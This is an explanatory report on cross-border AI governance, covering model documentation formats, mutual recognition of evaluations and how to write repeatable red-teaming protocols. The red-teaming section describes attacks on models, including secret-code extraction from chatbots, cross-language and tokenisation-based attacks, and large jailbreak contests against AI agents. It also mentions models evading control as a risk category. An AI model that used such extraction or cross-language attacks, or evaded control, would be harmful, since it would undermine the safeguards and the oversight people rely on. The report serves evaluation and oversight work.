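# Model documentation, red-teaming protocols and mutual recognition of evaluations in cross-border AI governance

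## What regulators gain by relying on each other's tests

Governments in several countries now examine the same AI models. They are most concerned about frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level available at the time. A handful of companies, nearly all American, build these models, and people use them almost everywhere. To examine a model, an authority reads the developer's documents about it and runs evaluations, which are planned tests of what the model can do or how it behaves, scored by a stated rule. It often adds red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system fail or cause harm. Some authorities work under a statute and others under voluntary agreements with developers, and they often use different forms, tests and vocabularies.

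Standard documentation, repeatable test procedures and agreements to recognise foreign results would let one country use evidence that another has already produced. The diplomatic case for them is easy to make because signatories of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands, agreed that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. It is harder to determine how much work these measures would save and what trade-offs they would involve.

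### One model, several authorities

Each additional authority that runs or requires tests of an AI model adds another round of similar work. In October 2026, for example, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, as The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The United States has its own testing centre in the Commerce Department. In the European Union, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity (external validity means that the results carry over to real conditions).

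Paperwork is the most visible part of the burden on firms. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) described firms as unsure which frameworks and standards to follow and whom to hire to check their compliance. The burden was light at first. In 2024, Howell and Ifayemi compared the documentation rules of eight frameworks in *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, written for the non-profit Partnership on AI. The frameworks gave so little detail on form and content that they hardly conflicted, but Howell and Ifayemi expected inconsistencies to appear as regulators filled in the detail, above all under the EU's AI Act.

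Every authority that wants to test unreleased models for itself also needs a negotiated understanding on access, or a law. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that the UK institute cannot compel a company to share a model and depends on goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Access returned after 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. It is unclear how much the institute lost in between. Ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, but the institute wrote that no organisation outside the US had Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. When Bloomberg pressed Narayan on how long the new understanding would last, he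 replied that one has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", in a report NDTV Profit carried as *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

Testing an AI model takes a lot of labour. An evaluator decides what to measure, picks the tasks and builds the harness, which is the software that gives the model prompts, tools and memory and limits its time. The evaluator then does capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings until the model performs as well as it can, before running the test, reading the transcripts and looking for bugs. In *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), the Washington think tank CSIS called it highly inefficient, and often prohibitively costly, to make companies prove a product safe by ten metrics in ten jurisdictions. Ten separate tests also yield less than ten times the knowledge of one. A July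 2026 commentary from the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, argued that the spread of home-made methods makes it much harder to compare results and learn from them collectively.

Finally, each authority interprets the results. Repeating this step has some value, because two governments can reasonably disagree about whether the same score on a test of hacking skill is too high. Countries can share measurements and still decide for themselves what is acceptable. CSIS compared shared definitions to a measuring stick on which each regulator picks the level it will tolerate.

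### Five degrees of reliance

The originating regulator is the authority that oversaw a test, and the receiving regulator is the foreign authority that might rely on it. The receiving regulator can rely on the originating regulator's work a little or a great deal.

| Degree of reliance | What the receiving regulator takes from abroad | What it still does itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exchanging information | Warnings, methods and findings | Its own forms, tests and conclusions |
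| 2. Accepting a document format | One file in an agreed layout | Reads the file, tests the model, draws conclusions |
| 3. Accepting test data | Measurements, with a record of how the evaluators obtained them | Judges the data against its own thresholds |
| 4. Accepting a certificate or inspection | A foreign body's finding that a model or company meets a stated requirement | Sets the requirement and checks that the certificate covers it |
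| 5. Accepting foreign rules as equivalent | The other country's rules and its enforcement of them | Watches whether the two sets of rules still serve the same aim |

Suppose a British team measures how often a model completes a simulated attack on a computer network. A Canadian regulator that accepts the data must trust the team's competence and honesty and know which test harness it used. If the regulator accepts a British certificate instead, it must also trust the British interpretation of the results. If Canada accepts British rules as equivalent to its own, it relies on rules that the UK Parliament may later amend without consulting Canada.

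Actual cooperation on frontier models is low on this scale. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) provides for regular exchanges on capabilities, risks and evaluation methods, and the two governments will explore coordinated evaluations. They hope to recognise good security practice through interoperable standards, but they have not undertaken to accept each other's test results. Global News's *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* describes the Paris signatories' plan for a public repository of risk assessments in a standard format. The repository would be a step towards a common document format.

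### Harmonisation, equivalence and mutual recognition

Writers on AI policy often use these terms loosely. Faveri and colleagues state in a footnote that harmonisation, interoperability and similar words all amount to simplifying the governance landscape. That is adequate for a survey of the field, but a regulator who receives a foreign test report needs to distinguish the terms because they differ in what each country gives up.

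Under harmonisation, both countries adopt the same rule. Under equivalence, the rules differ, but each country accepts that the other's rule achieves the same aim. Under mutual recognition, each country keeps its own rule and accepts foreign proof that a product meets it.

Two countries might both worry that AI models could help a novice make a biological weapon. Country A requires a written test of laboratory knowledge, while Country B requires a trial in which novices attempt laboratory tasks with and without the model. To harmonise, they would agree on a single test and pass mark. To declare equivalence, B would have to accept that A's written test protects the public as well as B's trial, and B's scientists might well refuse. With mutual recognition, an approved laboratory in A could run B's trial to B's specification, and B would accept the report.

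So mutual recognition alone does not reduce the number of different tests. The developer in this example still goes through both, but avoids a second laboratory and a second negotiation over access. Recognition saves the most effort where the rules are already similar, which is why work on common formats and methods usually has to come first. Howell and Ifayemi similarly distinguish policy interoperability, where the provisions of different frameworks align, from institutional interoperability, where the institutions' functions align closely enough for each to recognise the other's. They also warn against alignment on the lowest common denominator. Countries can agree most easily on a common form that contains only what the least demanding country already wanted, but such a form saves effort by discarding information.

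### The arithmetic of coordination

If ten developers report to eight regulators, and each regulator has its own form, the developers have to write 80 documents. A common form cuts that to ten, but each regulator still reads all ten, so there are still 80 readings. The common form therefore reduces work almost entirely for the developers.

Regulators who will not give up their own forms can draw up crosswalks, tables that map the fields of one framework onto those of another. Mapping every pair of *n* frameworks takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 crosswalks, so eight frameworks need 28. If each framework maps to one common format instead, eight are enough. Revising one of the eight forms then affects one crosswalk instead of seven, and adding a ninth framework requires one new crosswalk instead of eight. The drawback is that any field missing from the common format is lost in the conversion.

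These ratios are large, but they apply only to paperwork. To show the effect of including testing, we can use invented figures: one unit of labour to prepare a submission, one to review it, and eight to test a model.

| Arrangement (10 developers, 8 regulators) | Submissions prepared | Rounds of testing | Reviews | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate forms, separate tests | 80 | 80 | 80 | 800 |
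| Common form, separate tests | 10 | 80 | 80 | 730 |
| Common form, one round of tests that all accept | 10 | 10 | 80 | 170 |
| As above, but the other seven regulators each repeat a quarter of the tests | 10 | 27.5 | 80 | 310 |

The common form cuts the cost of preparing submissions by seven eighths but leaves all other costs unchanged, so at these prices it saves under 9% of the total. If testing were as cheap as filling in forms, it would save 29%. The more expensive the tests, the smaller the percentage a common form saves while every regulator still repeats them, and this pattern matters more than the exact prices. Most of the savings come from accepting each other's test data as well as a common format. Most of that gain remains even if every receiving country repeats a quarter of the tests.

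Testing capacity is also badly matched to where developers are. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the US Commerce Department's testing centre at $15 million and that of the UK institute at almost $90 million. Citing Stanford's AI Index, they add that American developers released 59 notable models last year and British developers one. An authority with less money than either has even more to gain from relying on foreign tests, since its realistic alternative may be not to test.

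### The Network

The obvious forum for this kind of sharing is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, launched the project at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the members established the network that November. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. The UK government announced the new name in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, after a meeting in San Diego, and became the network's coordinator.

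Members compare methods. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary of the San Diego talks, lists eight points of agreement, including that evaluators should explain their choices fully enough for others to replicate the results. It also lists five open questions, one of which is how flexible a report template should be, so members have yet to settle the design of a common template.

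The first agreed guidance followed in July 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. To help compare results across borders, it distinguishes scoring, which should always be the same, from prompts and settings, which need not be, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model could do. It does not cover red-teaming, tests of AI agents or the interpretation of results, which a receiving regulator would want help with. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) promises further work, especially on agents.

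As of mid-November 2026, the Network has published only guidance of this kind and some joint tests, none of which commits a member to accept another member's result. The members' aims are also not purely scientific. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, has said that its AI centre will use the discussions to advocate for American interests as well as for good measurement.

### Shared results, shared mistakes

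The main reason for caution is that a regulator that relies on another's test also takes on its errors. If one team elicits a model's abilities poorly, the model looks weaker than it is, and every regulator that accepts the result will underestimate it. Alex Mallen of the research non-profit Redwood Research told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very difficult to ensure that results are very informative outside the specific settings of the test. The Network's members also agree that safeguards may work differently from one language to another, so a sound test in English in London may mislead a regulator in Nairobi.

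Suppose any one team has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous capability. If eight regulators rely on one team, there is a 20% chance that all eight miss it. If eight teams test independently, the chance that they all miss it falls to about one in 390,000 (0.2⁸), and the first team to find it can warn the rest.

Real teams are far less independent than that. They draw on the same public benchmarks, and several national institutes already run their tests on Inspect, the UK institute's open-source software, so one flaw in a shared tool could mislead them all even without formal mutual recognition. Duplication therefore adds less safety than the calculation suggests, and regulators lose less by giving it up. The same problem affects the cautious arrangement in the table, where partial repetition adds 140 units to the total cost. A second team that copies the first team's prompts and harness will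 mostly reproduce the first team's result, including any mistake. To catch a missed capability, it has to try to get more out of the model than the first team did.

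## Documenting a model once for several regulators

The simplest thing regulators can share is a file in an agreed format. Most formats now in use are based partly on the model card, a structured document that describes what a model is, its purpose, how its developer tested it and where it fails.

### From model cards to system cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. Their card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. "Factors" are the groups of people and the conditions across which a model's performance may vary. The quantitative analyses give separate results for each, to keep a good average from hiding bad results for some people. One worked example was a program that detects smiles in photographs,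 which could do well overall and still misjudge older men.

The format suited models with one job. A general-purpose model has no single task to score, and people use it through filters, instructions and tools that change what it does. Developers therefore began publishing system cards, which are longer reports on a model as released, including its safeguards and safety tests. OpenAI issued one for GPT-4 in March 2023. Many of the old headings survive, but frontier developers now give much more space to dangerous capabilities than Mitchell and colleagues did. Each developer also chooses its own headings, so a regulator comparing two system cards must look for the same fact in different places and may find that one company left it out.

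Governments also need some facts that developers will not publish. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers share different information with different recipients. Governments would receive all of it, including details of upcoming training runs. Independent experts would receive only the material on risks, incidents and safeguards. Other developers would receive the same material as the experts if they contributed reports of their own. Kolt and colleagues concede that the division is untidy, because a new technique for making a model behave as intended is both a safety measure and an advance in what the developer can build. Lawmakers have since made different choices about who receives what.

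### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation since August 2025. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, written by independent experts and published in July 2025. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

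Signatories fill in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. It has columns for the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator), national authorities, and downstream firms that build the model into their products, but none for the public. Some figures are less precise for some readers than for others.

| Field in the EU form | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream firms |
|---|---|---|---|
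| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Training time | Days, and days of hardware use | A range of months | Nothing |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Training energy | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |
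| Training process and design choices | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Types of data source, and data cleaning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended uses and acceptable-use policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware and software needed to run it | Nothing | Nothing | Yes |

Downstream firms receive their part of the documentation without asking, but authorities receive theirs only when the AI Office requests it. National authorities must go through the AI Office. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary. The recommended length is 20 words for the model's architecture and 400 for the training process. The form has no field for test results.

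The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice expects a Safety and Security Model Report only from developers of the most advanced models, which the AI Act classes as carrying systemic risk. The developer describes the model and its behaviour, explains how it identified, analysed and reduced the risks, and justifies its decision to release the model. It also includes any reports from outside evaluators and sends the full report to the AI Office. The developer publishes a summary only to the extent needed to assess or reduce the risks.

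### What California, New York and the G7 require

In California most of the documentation is public. The state's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and has applied since January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. By the day of release the developer must publish a transparency report with seven items:

- its web address
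- a way for people to contact it
- the release date
- the languages the model supports
- the types of output it produces
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on use

A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also state the extent to which outside evaluators took part and what else it did to follow its published safety framework. It may put all this in a system card.

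The main exception to public disclosure concerns the risk from a developer's internal use of its models. Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of this risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they specify. A developer may also redact its public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

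New York's RAISE Act has the same list of items. Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the legislature agreed to align it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments in March 2026. The section takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* (checked on 24 October 2026), so no developer has yet had to publish a report under it.

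The two states differ more in how they run the system. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the confidential summaries go to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which must agree to any schedule other than quarterly. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the office will publish a list of those who have filed and may fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file or to correct false information. The department can also write rules, so the two states' requirements may diverge again.

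Both laws already contain a limited equivalence clause. Each state may let a developer follow a designated federal rule instead of the state's own rule on reporting safety incidents, if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. The clauses don't cover foreign rules or transparency reports.

The OECD runs the reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima Process, which is voluntary and documents organisations more than models. The OECD publishes the reports it receives, and the first round produced 25, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. In May 2026 it launched version 2.0, which has separate questions for model developers, application developers and firms that only deploy AI. More than 50 organisations have pledged to use it, ranging from OpenAI and Microsoft to a preparatory school (OECD, 2026). In the original questionnaire, the OECD asked how often an organisation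 updates its public documentation and whether that documentation includes evaluation results. A regulator can use the answers to see where to look for evaluation results, but not to find out how a particular model scored.

A Kenyan regulator can therefore read a developer's Californian report on the day of release but cannot see the much more technically detailed EU form, which the EU authorities have to keep confidential. The developer could send Kenya a copy itself, but it may see no reason to. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument that AI compliance is easy to divide by country, because a company can keep the model the same everywhere while preparing full paperwork for Europe and the minimum elsewhere. It also cites the opposite view, that the EU code's safety measures apply to the model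 itself and so become the worldwide baseline. That view may well be right about safeguards, which go wherever the model goes, but it gives a developer no reason to share the form.

### A crosswalk for one model

Alder 2 is a hypothetical model that produces text. A large developer trains it with 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations, then releases it in the United States on 3 March 2027 and in the EU two weeks later. A crosswalk between the EU documents and the American reports would look like this.

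| Field | EU documents | California and New York reports | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 3 March; 17 March in the EU | 3 March | Unchanged |
| Type of output | Text, with a maximum length | Text | Unchanged |
| Intended uses | Programming and office work | Programming and office work | Unchanged |
| Model version | Unique identifier and names of public versions | No identifier; a new report for each new or substantially modified model | Needs conversion |
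| Training compute | 3.2 × 10²⁶ operations | No figure; the duty begins above 10²⁶ | Needs conversion |
| Serious risk | "Systemic risk" | "Catastrophic risk" | Needs conversion |
| Sources of training data | Web crawling, user data and so on | No field | No counterpart |
| Risk from the developer's internal use | No field in the form | Confidential summary | No counterpart |

Readers can tell from the EU training compute figure that Alder 2 is above the American threshold, but the American report tells them only that the total is above 10²⁶ operations, which could mean 1.1 × 10²⁶ or thirty times that. The developer also has to check which training it counted. California and New York include later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, even when a developer applies them to an earlier model. If the original training run took 9 × 10²⁵ operations and later training added 2 × 10²⁵, the total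 is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model falls under both states' laws. Until the Commission sets a calculation method, developers describe their own on the EU form. The crosswalk therefore needs a note on method beside the number.

Model versions are harder to match because each large developer decides, in its own safety framework, which changes are substantial enough to require a new American report. One report on Alder 2 might cover four versions that have separate names in the EU form. The form's proof-of-identity field can hold a hash, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. This works when the developer distributes the files. For a model that runs only on the developer's servers, the form accepts a web address, but the developer can replace the model without changing the address.

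Filling in the field on serious risk requires judgement because the state and EU definitions differ. In both states, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or a model that evades control. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk sets no such thresholds and includes effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the two regimes which found that catastrophic risk has no direct EU counterpart.

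Suppose the developer finds that Alder 2 could run a persuasive campaign of political manipulation that injures nobody. The developer could honestly report no catastrophic risk to California and a serious systemic risk to the EU. If a crosswalk copied the answer given to California into the EU field, the EU file would be wrong.

### Machine-readable documentation

Software could do the clerical part of this work if developers used fixed field names and units. The EU distributes its form as a Word document, and the American laws only require developers to publish their reports on their websites. In a machine-readable format such as JSON, each value has a standard label, so a program can find missing fields, compare two models or fill in another country's form.

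Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for a global format of this kind, modelled on the protocols of ISO, the international standards body. Each AI system would carry a "risk manifest" covering its identity, purpose, data sources, performance, known limitations, bias, energy use and security. Another section would map the system onto the EU's risk tiers, the functions in NIST's risk framework and other national schemes. Each country would keep its own thresholds. They cite as a precedent the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a program, which spread without a treaty because the US government began to require it from suppliers.

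However, the same term can refer to different measures, as with bias. Suppose a model screens loan applications from two groups of 100 people, with 50 creditworthy applicants in the first group and 25 in the second. It approves 80% of the creditworthy applicants in each group and nobody else. Under the definition called equal opportunity, the model is perfectly fair because creditworthy people have the same chance of approval in both groups. Demographic parity instead compares overall approval rates, which are 40% for the first group and 20% for the second. A field labelled "fairness" that records the ratio between the groups' rates could therefore correctly contain either 1.0 or 0.5 for the same model.

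Wasi and colleagues anticipate this. They would make developers state which definition they used, which groups they compared, the result and each country's threshold, rather than choose one definition for everyone. This is a good solution where the definition is a formula, provided developers fill in all the parts. The paper's own short sample manifest gives a score of 0.92 for "equalized odds" without naming the groups. The solution is much weaker for serious risk, because two regulators who disagree about whether manipulation counts have no formula to exchange. The paper specifies metrics in detail for bias, energy use and data sources. A regulator of frontier models worries more about biological weapons and hacking, which would have to go in the general fields for security and ethics.

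Wasi and colleagues also discuss the objection that standards fall behind the technology. They suggest a stable core that changes every few years, with separate modules that can be updated faster. This structure would suit the dates, identifiers and compute figures in the crosswalk above, but it would not settle which risks a regulator ought to care about.

### How good the documentation is

A common format is of little use if developers don't fill it in. Liang and colleagues (2024) studied 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Developers filled in the section on training most often, and those on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. The people who uploaded those cards were a large, varied group under no particular legal duty to complete them. By contrast, the frontier developers of 2026 are a few companies that publish long system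 cards, and the EU and California now require some of the content.

The best recent evidence on large companies is an annual index by researchers at Stanford and other universities. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), drew on the model card paper and others for its 100 indicators, such as whether a developer discloses the size of its model. For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of these submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers collected the information for the other six, partly with an AI agent whose findings they checked by hand.

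The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Disclosure fell by less than the scores suggest, because the researchers rewrote the indicators and made several of them harder to meet. But some of the decline is real. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

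The details matter more to a regulator than the average. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, scored zero on basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. The EU form has fields for these facts, so the AI Office may be able to obtain them even though the public cannot. Wan and colleagues also found that companies usually publish evaluation results but often disclose too little about their methods for anyone else to repeat the work. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, which a regulator needs to know to tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

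Companies that signed the EU code scored slightly higher than those that had not. This is weak evidence that the code improves disclosure, since more open companies may be more likely to sign. The index also counts only public information, and scoring ended before California's law took effect. The next edition should better show whether a legal duty to publish affects disclosure.

### What a signed claim is worth

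A card with a perfect score can still be wrong, because the index rewards disclosure and a company can fully disclose a badly run test. Suppose Alder 2's developer fills in every field and sincerely reports that the model gives novices no significant help in making a biological weapon, but its testers used poor prompts and missed what the model can do. The card's conclusion would then be false. The card also describes only one version of the model. If the developer retrains Alder 2 in June, the March card may no longer fit the model that customers use.

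Wasi and colleagues point out that a digital signature can prove that nobody altered a result after the developer signed it, but not that the developer ran a fair test. They propose that independent auditors repeat evaluations on the same test data, identified by its hash.

Defenders of documentation can reply that a signed and dated claim makes someone answerable for it. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers must keep the unredacted text for five years, so investigators can compare what they published with what they withheld. But the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. It should therefore deter a company from hiding a bad result, and perhaps from ignoring obvious flaws in a test, but it will rarely penalize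 an honest team that used accepted methods and missed something. The maximum penalty is only 0.2% of the $500 million in revenue at which a company counts as large. Only California's attorney general can bring the case, so a foreign regulator that relied on the statement depends on California to act.

The other half of the reply seems stronger for a regulator that can do some testing of its own, because a written claim gives it something to check. How much it can check depends on the wording. "We found no significant uplift" is almost impossible to refute. "This version failed all 50 attempts at this task on 12 February, with these tools and this time limit" is specific enough for a second team to test in an afternoon, if it has access to the same version. None of the forms described here requires this much detail about individual tests, so a regulator that wants to spot-check a developer's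 results has to ask for it separately.

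## Writing a red-teaming protocol that another team can repeat

When a test uses a set task, a second team can run the same task and check whether the model fails it 50 times. Red-teaming is harder to repeat because testers invent attacks as they go, dropping the ones that lead nowhere and building on the ones that nearly work. A skilled team with a month may break a system that a weaker team found solid after an afternoon, even if both report honestly. A foreign regulator who reads "our red team found no serious problems" therefore learns little without knowing who the testers were, what they had access to and how long they tried.

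A red-teaming protocol can keep test conditions the same for two teams, though it cannot make them equally imaginative. Regulators then have some chance of working out why the teams' results differ.

### Different activities under one name

The term "red-teaming" comes from computer security, where a red team attacks its own organisation's systems to expose weaknesses. For AI, the Atlantic Council found in 2024 that there was no consensus on what counts as red-teaming, or on which other tests evaluators need alongside it. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) defines it as checking a system's defences from an attacker's point of view. In its first challenge, in 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) instead told red-teamers to act like ordinary users and avoid hacking techniques, because it wanted to know whether cultural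 stereotypes turn up in everyday use (*Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*, 2025). IMDA's second challenge, in January 2026, was closer to the Japanese definition. Testers tried to extract secret codes from simulated applications (*Challenge Report*, 2026).

| | Japan's guide | Singapore, 2024 | Singapore, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Test defences against attackers | Find cultural bias in ordinary use | Extract protected data |
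| Testers | Attack planners and experts on the system, with advice from specialists in its field | 54 experts in person, mainly on language and culture; 308 people online | More than 80, from AI, security, linguistics and sociology |
| Knowledge of the system | None, partial or full | Models under code names | Underlying model undisclosed |
| Limit on effort | Set for each exercise | Up to three prompts per attempt | Three hours; no brute-force attacks |
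| What counts as a success | Criteria set in advance | An annotator accepts the tester's claim | The tester submits the hidden code |

An international standard could settle the vocabulary, but the main candidate is far from ready. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* is to cover definitions, attack routes, and methods for planning and conducting red-teaming. The project has been at the same early stage since 15 April 2025, and the listing from the German standards body DIN, *Artificial intelligence*, still showed it as an approved work item in August 2026. A working group has drafted a companion document on systems that generate text, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, whose summary lists Part 7 among the "existing standards" it builds on. ISO/IEC published the general overview, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), in November 2025.

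The Japan AI Safety Institute's red-teaming guide, published in September 2024 and expanded in March 2025, is usable now, though the institute promises further revisions. It is written for companies that develop or provide AI systems, not for regulators who want to rely on each other's evaluations. For conventional security testing, it refers readers to SP 800-115, NIST's 2008 guide to testing information security. NIST also held a public red-teaming pilot online in autumn 2024, according to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025). Humane Intelligence, the non-profit that ran the pilot with NIST, later helped organise Singapore's first challenge, so at least some methods are already used in more than one country. But the Network's July 2026 guidance doesn't cover red-teaming, so regulators who want a common protocol will have to write most of it themselves.

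### The harm, the system and the access

A protocol begins with the harm the testers are looking for and a threat model, which describes the attacker and the attacker's resources. For Alder 2, the hypothetical model from the previous section, the opening might read: "A customer with an ordinary paid account and no training in hacking gets Alder 2 to help break into a company's network." A team that assumed the attacker was a foreign intelligence service with its own copy of the model would run a different test.

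Local knowledge helps in choosing which harms to test. Before the 2024 challenge, IMDA held two workshops at which participants from nine countries chose the kinds of bias that worried them most. The Indian participants added caste and the South Koreans added physical appearance, neither of which was among the nine categories IMDA had brought. Regulators could agree on a common list of harms and let each country add its own, as long as the report separates the two sets of results.

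The testers then record exactly which system they attacked. They need to record more than the model's version number, because the Japan AI Safety Institute warns that a company can plug a well-tested model into its own product and still end up with an insecure system. Testers should therefore list each safeguard and state whether it was on. Testing with the filters on shows how hard they are to get past, and turning them off shows what the model would do for someone who succeeded.

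Small differences between copies of a system can matter too. In 2026, IMDA gave each tester a different secret code to prevent cheating. Cambodian testers put the same harmless-looking question in Khmer to two copies of a chatbot that differed only in the code they held. One copy revealed its full code and the other revealed nothing. IMDA thinks the leaked code was probably revealed partly because it was an unfamiliar string of characters. Each copy was run only once, so the difference could also be due to chance. If IMDA is right, using different codes meant that the testers were not all attacking the same system.

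Access covers both knowledge and permission. In black-box testing the team knows nothing about the system's internal structure, in white-box testing it knows enough about that structure to use it in planning the tests, and grey-box testing falls in between. Permission includes the number of queries allowed and whether the developer will suspend accounts that look abusive. Testers who are exempt from suspension can keep going longer than a real customer could. Without an exemption, they may lose their accounts halfway through, and a regulator could wrongly find the shortened test reassuring.

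### Testers, hours and attack budget

A report should give the testers' relevant experience, the languages they worked in and the total hours they spent on attacks. "Five experts for a week" might mean 200 hours of attacks, or 40 hours of attacks and four days of meetings. IMDA gave its testers a training session in both years because many of them knew languages and cultures better than they knew AI. A second team would need to include that training to repeat the exercise.

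The attack budget is everything the testers can use, including attempts, money, computing power and help from other AI models. Gray Swan (2025), a company that runs public red-teaming contests, showed what testers can find with a large budget. In a month-long challenge it ran with the UK institute, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to carry out 44 kinds of harmful behaviour, and about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. The Decoder reported the results under the headline *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*.

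The participants averaged about 1,860 attempts for each combination of model and behaviour. Even if every attempt had the same 3.4% chance of success, a small team that could make only 20 attempts per combination would find nothing in about half of the combinations (0.966²⁰ ≈ 0.50), and could report that result in good faith.

The protocol should also describe how testers are rewarded. Gray Swan awarded $171,800 in prizes. In Singapore's 2024 challenge, testers earned three points for a success with one prompt, two points for two prompts and one point for three. IMDA chose this scoring because it wanted material for automated tests that use single prompts. It then found that 86.1% of the successes took only one prompt. That result reflects both how easily the models produced stereotypes and the incentive to use fewer prompts.

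### Counting a success

IMDA's 2026 rule is simple because a tester either submitted the right code or did not. It suits harms that consist of leaking a known piece of text. For Alder 2, the protocol has to define what counts as "help" with a break-in. Otherwise one team will include any answer that mentions hacking tools, and another only instructions that work.

Teams must also agree on which attempts to include in the denominator. The results of the two Singapore challenges can't be compared directly because they use different denominators. In 2024, annotators accepted 49.2% of the English conversations that testers had flagged as biased. In 2026, attacks that exploit gaps between languages succeeded in 48.15% of English attempts. The 2024 figure leaves out every attempt that the tester did not flag, so it measures how often annotators agreed with testers. It could stay at 49.2% even if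 the models became much safer and testers flagged far fewer conversations.

This affects one of IMDA's main findings. Annotators accepted 67.2% of flagged conversations in regional languages, well above the English figure, which IMDA took to mean that safeguards may be weaker outside English. IMDA warned that the testers' fluency could have influenced the result. The graders could have influenced it too, because staff affiliated with IMDA scored the English conversations while an annotator from each country scored the regional ones. The 2026 results are better evidence because they do not depend on a grader's opinion. Attacks that exploit how a model splits text into units succeeded in 21.6% of attempts in English and an average of 52.5% in regional languages. But attacks based on social and cultural conventions worked more often in English, at 37.6% compared with 26.3% in regional languages.

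Graders will disagree where the rule calls for judgement. IMDA's annotators struggled to sort borderline answers into "harmful" and "not harmful", and some wondered whether a sliding scale would work better. In one case, a man from the Indian state of Bihar asked for help finding a partner, and the model suggested cities in Bihar. A tester flagged this as bias, but IMDA thought it might be unfair to penalise the model, since many people look for a partner from their own region.

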